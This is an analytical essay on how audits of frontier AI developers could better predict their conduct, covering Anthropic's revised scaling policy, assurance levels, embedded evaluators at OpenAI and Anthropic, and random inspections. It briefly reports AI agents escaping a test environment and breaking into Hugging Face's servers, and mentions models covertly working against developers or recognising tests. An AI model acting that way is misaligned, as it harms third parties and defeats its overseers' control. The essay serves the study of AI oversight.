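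Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. An auditor would have the same difficulty, and might have to examine several companies to tell whether one had kept its promises. Judging by the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these provisions were still in place in July.

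### A failed promise or a corrected mistake

Gallagher thinks the episode confirms that companies abandon voluntary promises when they become burdensome. She notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A prediction made beforehand deserves more weight than one recalled afterwards. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, asked people to note that he had been right to call the policy empty. One reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked in reply where he had written this in advance.

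Karnofsky rejects the idea that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and says he never meant them to make one company stop while others continued. METR's original proposal let developers include an escape clause for that case, provided they openly admitted that they were using it and that their work was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that its policy was a firm promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

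Karnofsky's most important argument is that the old rule could bias Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down, perhaps for years, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes that such incentives could give a misleading picture of the risk. If so, a clean record under the old policy might have meant only that Anthropic kept judging its models to be just below the thresholds.

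The timing fits both readings. Anthropic changed the rule openly and before it applied, which is more honest than breaking it or quietly misjudging a model. But Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so the promise was about to become hard to keep. Because Anthropic dropped it first, nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it.

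The company was also not fully open about its changes. It explained at length why it was giving up the unilateral pause, but on Zhu's strict reading it made 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision without announcing them. It never mentioned, for example, that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

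Dropping the promise to pause is fairly weak evidence about Anthropic's character, because a committed company might have done the same. Suppose an opportunistic company would drop such a promise 90% of the time, and a committed company that had come to think the promise harmful would drop it 60% of the time. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of commitment at 40%. The episode is better evidence about how well this kind of promise lasts. In May 2025 Anthropic had a record of introducing costly safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Anyone who inferred from that record that the promise to pause would last would have been wrong within a year.

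### When the people change

Karnofsky believes that these policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate to make Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, met with these teams regularly. When someone suggested relaxing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next published report on the subject.

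A habit like that can survive any one engineer leaving, as long as the company still has to publish the report, but it is less likely to survive new leaders who don't mind explaining why they relaxed a safeguard. Karnofsky expects staff to work towards the company's new safety goals partly because missing them would annoy the leadership and affect performance reviews. That incentive lasts only while the leadership cares about the goals.

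Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. New people in those posts could apply the same text quite differently, and an auditor who checked only that the posts were filled and the approvals signed would not notice. Other provisions would make such a change harder to hide, such as those that let most staff read the full risk reports and report suspected violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer.

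Even modest turnover soon changes the membership of a small group. If five people must approve each major release, and each independently has an 80% chance of staying each year, the chance that all five remain after two years is only 11%. A two-year-old record would therefore probably describe decisions by a group whose membership has since changed. The record may still be a good guide if the newcomers follow the same procedure and share their predecessors' views, but it is much less reliable if the members who left were the ones who used to object.

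Anthropic's policy is also an example of how one person's arrival can help change a company's rules. Karnofsky joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main concern, began pressing for the new approach the following month and led the work on it until it took effect a year later. He cannot have been the only cause, since the board had to approve the change and the company's leaders may have wanted it anyway. He had also promoted the original approach before concluding that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. A forecast can therefore fail even when the people stay, because they may change their minds.

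A change of ownership can have wider effects, because a buyer with control of a company can usually replace the directors who approve its policies. After a takeover, a clean record is therefore better evidence about routine testing that the buyer leaves alone than about release decisions that the buyer now controls. Investors can also influence a developer without buying it. Gallagher reports Hermle and Leicht's argument that training the most advanced models costs so much that even a company founded for safety must satisfy the people who provide its money and computing power. A developer that had paid for its early models with a patient founder's money might therefore behave differently once it needed billions from outside, even if its managers and framework stayed the same.

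## How audits of AI developers could be made more informative

Auditors can collect evidence that predicts a developer's later conduct better than a yearly check of documents on an announced date does, though they cannot keep the developer from changing its owners, staff or promises. Companies and evaluators are now negotiating the terms of such audits, and details such as who picks the employees an auditor may interview will affect how much outsiders can learn.

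### What a useful record would contain

Predicting a developer's conduct requires evidence of what it did when it did not expect to be checked, because a developer that complies only to avoid being caught has no reason to comply then. It also requires records of past decisions with stakes similar to those of the decision being predicted. For a high-stakes decision, three releases that the company badly wanted to make are more informative than fifty routine filings.

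The auditor should be independent, which depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor as well as on who writes the report. Standards should stay the same from one audit to the next. If the developer has rewritten its framework between audits, the auditor can judge its conduct against both the old and new versions, so that the developer can't improve its record by promising less.

Auditors should also publish a list of what they asked to examine and could not. Suppose 10% of developers are hiding a serious fault in their release procedures. Those developers refuse an auditor access to the release files 60% of the time, while the others refuse 20% of the time for ordinary confidentiality reasons. A refusal then raises the probability of a hidden fault from 10% to 25%. A reader told only that the auditor "found no faults in the material examined" would not know to raise their estimate.

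These aims can conflict because a developer can more easily prepare for a standard that never changes. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping the standard fixed but varying unpredictably which evidence it examines.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from more than twenty organisations, grades audits from 1 to 4 by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It calls these grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

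AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. An auditor at this level might be unable to tell that a test log was incomplete. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole company. For example, the auditor might read the minutes of a release meeting and interview attendees instead of accepting a summary. The proposal sets this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

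An AAL-3 auditor would assume still less when examining the company's systems, procedures and risks. Auditors at AAL-4 could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so the proposal calls for research and early trials.

Deeper audits require more access to the model's internals and training, and to the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share.

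How long an audit lasts and how long its findings stay valid matter at every level, because a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The proposal therefore calls for each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they change. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change often.

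A higher level makes the account of past conduct more accurate, but doesn't necessarily help predict unwatched conduct, since the developer would know how closely the auditors were looking. Automatic expiry might improve forecasts more. If a finding about release decisions lapsed whenever the chief executive changed, a regulator would know not to rely on it after that.

The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three groups that assess AI models and would probably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. Their interest in the outcome is not a reason to reject it.

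### Reviewing promises and reviewing tests

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower kind of audit, in which an outsider assesses whether a company is following its own safety framework. They expect these reviews to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they identify are the risk to information security, the expense and possible damage to the company's reputation.

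A company that wants a review must decide who conducts it, which sources the reviewer may use, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. Homewood and colleagues describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each decision. Because a company can choose a different level for each, it could open nearly all its files to a reviewer and still publish almost nothing, which would help its board but not its customers.

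These reviews cover the developer's conduct directly, but reviewers can check little if the framework is vaguely worded. The reviews would be more informative if they also included the number of promises specific enough to test.

Developers have described outside assessment mainly as a check on models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes regulatory compliance and broader auditing. It distinguishes three functions of assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing its safety claims with methods the assessors choose themselves, and adding expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

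Confirmation is the most useful of these for judging conduct. The assessor may rerun tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to a release decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who rerun tests commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Checking these results could reveal whether a company tends to resolve doubts in its own favour. One mistake that made a release easier may be innocent, but if eight of ten did so, chance would be a poor explanation. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make a release easier or harder, the probability that eight or more of ten would make it easier is only about 5%.

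An assessor needs access to the original procedures to repeat a developer's tests, and some results will still vary because models do not always give the same answer twice. Developers also decide when to bring assessors in and how much they can examine, so a company could limit them to its best-run tests.

### Access like an employee's

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works temporarily inside an AI company, with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot see what the model did inside the company beforehand, whether the company's monitors covered every use, or how staff responded to a warning. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the argument,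 but a recent event supports it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A check just before release would have come too late to catch this.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same.

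Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models.

This is broad access, but Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would supply their own funding.

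OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI must agree the models, periods and questions |
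| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

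All four firms will have access that outsiders normally lack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

Assessors embedded at OpenAI have much less freedom than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies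 that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

A month earlier, METR had said that it would ideally have access to a codebase and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

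Zvi Mowshowitz, on his Substack thezvi, welcomes the projects but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters more for forecasts than the missing Slack access, because the assessments will mostly produce evidence about models and tests, and only indirect evidence about the company's conduct.

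### Redactions and what employees say

Apollo Research will publish two reports, but the agreements leave OpenAI some control over publication. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo's team for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. It may not do either solely because the material reflects badly on the company.

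In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If a redaction weakens the support for a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers so. This largely meets the need for a list of what an auditor could not examine, but readers still have to trust Apollo's judgement about evidence they can't see.

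The terms on employees' statements are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a month. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the statement, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that OpenAI may learn what an employee told Apollo and, if the employee's team is small, could probably guess who spoke.

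Before choosing assessors, OpenAI made known that its principles for outside assessment include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker. To keep the record useful for forecasts, the published report should state when the assessor found the fault, how long the company took to fix it, and whether the company already knew about it.

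### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which conducted an outside examination of the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say which messages it objected to. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

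Balesni wrote that, in his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

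OpenAI said on 9 October that an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, and it signed the four agreements the following month. According to Mowshowitz, all three former employees regard the agreements' terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

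Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the alleged breach was. That may be legitimate, since companies usually keep personnel matters private. But the dispute affects later audits either way. An employee who knows that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR, but not what he allegedly did wrong, has a reason to tell Apollo's team as little as possible. So if few employees raise concerns during the assessment, that will be weak evidence that they have none.

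### Surprise visits and preserved logs

An auditor who arrives on a random date may see an ordinary day. One random visit a year is not enough, because after a visit in February the company knows that no auditor will return before January. A better method is to give every week the same chance of a visit, regardless of when the last one was. With a chance of 1 in 26 each week, the company would have two visits a year on average and a 13% chance of having none in a given year.

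Auditors can estimate the company's observation gap by comparing random, unannounced visits with announced ones. The company would have to vet the auditors for security in advance and keep their access open all year, which gives thieves more accounts to steal and more people to impersonate. The main weakness of random visits is that they will usually miss the most important events. If a developer makes four major release decisions a year, each in a different week, a visit in a random week has only about an 8% chance of coinciding with one. Random visits are therefore better suited to checking safeguards that should work every day, such as access controls.

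Auditors can examine rare decisions afterwards if the company keeps records that it cannot secretly alter. The company can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's logs and deposit it with an outsider while keeping the logs itself. If anyone later changes even one character of the logs, the hash will almost certainly no longer match. The hash reveals nothing useful about the logs' contents, so the company discloses them only when an auditor opens the logs. However, the archive would collect sensitive material in one place, where a single theft could expose it all.

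An auditor with little time could check every high-stakes decision and a random sample of the rest. If 20 of 200 routine decisions broke the rules, a sample of 20 would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one decision broke the rules, the chance would fall to 10%.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how much work such checks involve. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

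Lawsuits can uncover records that nobody prepared for an audit. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the court may order OpenAI to hand over messages that staff didn't expect outsiders to read, which could be excellent evidence of how the company behaves when it isn't being watched.

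People who expect an auditor or a court to read their messages write less down. A matching code shows that nobody altered the log, but the log may still be incomplete, because a manager who wants to skip a test can phone someone instead of writing. Auditors can look for gaps, such as a major release with no recorded discussion, but they can't reconstruct an unrecorded conversation.

### Changing the auditor and the source of payment

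When a new auditor makes the later visit, a fall in findings is less likely to result from the auditor's familiarity with the company. Familiarity sometimes caused such falls in the Florida restaurant inspections. A new auditor also has no earlier conclusions to defend. But rotation exposes the company's secrets to more people. If a team of six is replaced every year, 30 people will have had access to them in five years.

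There may also be no suitable auditor to rotate to, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, few organisations can do this work. A new team might spend months learning how the company operates. A cheaper alternative is to have a second team examine the same sample of records every few years without seeing the first team's conclusions. The difference between their findings would show how much the record depends on who compiled it.

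Developers could pay fees into a fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Evidence that inspectors are more lenient towards firms that hire and pay them, such as the Gujarat experiment, supports this change. A positive report would then be less likely to reflect the auditor's hope of another contract. The body would need to know the scope of each audit but few technical secrets, so there would be little harm to confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats new ways of paying auditors as urgent. It also recommends standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

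An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR took no fee for its recent assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. The independent body would therefore need the power to decide what auditors see as well as who pays them.

### Employees who report problems

Employees are present when auditors are not, so they can report conduct that a company does not expect outsiders to check. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals at OpenAI show the risks of letting companies supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but any audit that relies on interviews is weaker when the company can dismiss the people who know most about its faults.

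A law could protect employees' reports to a small group of officials or auditors cleared to hear any of the company's secrets. Employees would not have to judge which details they may share, and the company could not call such a conversation a leak. But even one careless recipient might reveal how to build or steal a model.

Companies can reasonably object that such protection might shield an employee who had mishandled secrets, or who made a false accusation to avoid being fired for poor work. Limiting the protection to disclosures made to the designated recipients would help, since sending the same files to a journalist or a rival would remain punishable. An independent tribunal could hear disputed cases in private.

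Even when the law protects employees who report misconduct, the number of reports is a poor measure of conduct, because employees may stay silent whether they are afraid or content. An auditor could instead ask all employees whether they have seen someone skip a required test. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" after heads, and answers truthfully after tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees have probably seen a test skipped. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise, and with 100 employees the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

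### Easing oversight one step at a time

A regulator that wants to know how a developer behaves with less supervision could reduce supervision in one area. It might stop routine checks of the company's internal tests for a year, keep its other checks, and then reconstruct ten of the unchecked decisions from preserved logs. Watchful, the hypothetical developer that breaks the rules in 60% of cases when it expects no detection, would have about a 1% chance of committing two or fewer violations in those ten decisions, compared with 93% for Steady, which breaks the rules in 10% of such cases.

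Of all the measures, this one comes closest to testing whether good conduct lasts when oversight is reduced. It also improves security in the meantime, because fewer outsiders need access. If the regulator chose the area at random from several that qualified, the developer could not steer the choice towards the one it managed best.

The calculation holds only if the developer doesn't expect the later check. A regulator could hide its plan once, but it would lose developers' trust and could hardly do so again. An opportunistic developer may also behave well through every small step while waiting for a larger gain, as in Sobel's model. A regulator should therefore not infer from careful filing that it can relax its checks on dangerous releases. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, an experiment with weaker oversight would risk the harm that oversight is meant to prevent.

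### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for an assessment due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI knows about the review, so careful work during those six weeks will reveal little about its habits. But Transluce may also read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI produced at least some of these before it knew Transluce would examine them, so they are better evidence of its normal practice, particularly if Transluce rather than OpenAI selects the sample.

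In the pilot, Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses. Outside assurance has been weakest for such models, but Transluce is allowed to publish results only on released ones. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board will have better evidence about internal use than any regulator or customer who relies on the public report. The pilot does not cover how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions, which the two organisations intend to examine in a longer assessment in early 2027.

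Transluce takes no payment beyond computing power, equipment and office space, and it controls the text of its report apart from redactions. But OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI could also decline to go ahead with the 2027 assessment, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, but both are part of the OpenAI organisation.

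Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators. Using a stable standard will help readers compare the pilot with later assessments. The 2027 assessment will have broader access, though, so more findings would not show that OpenAI's testing had become worse.

The pilot is strongest in disclosing what the assessors could not examine. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Unlike the test results, this record will be direct evidence of OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI refuses in December to show how it handled a failed test, and refuses again during the 2027 assessment, which is meant to have broader access, a regulator can take that into account before agreeing to inspect it less often.
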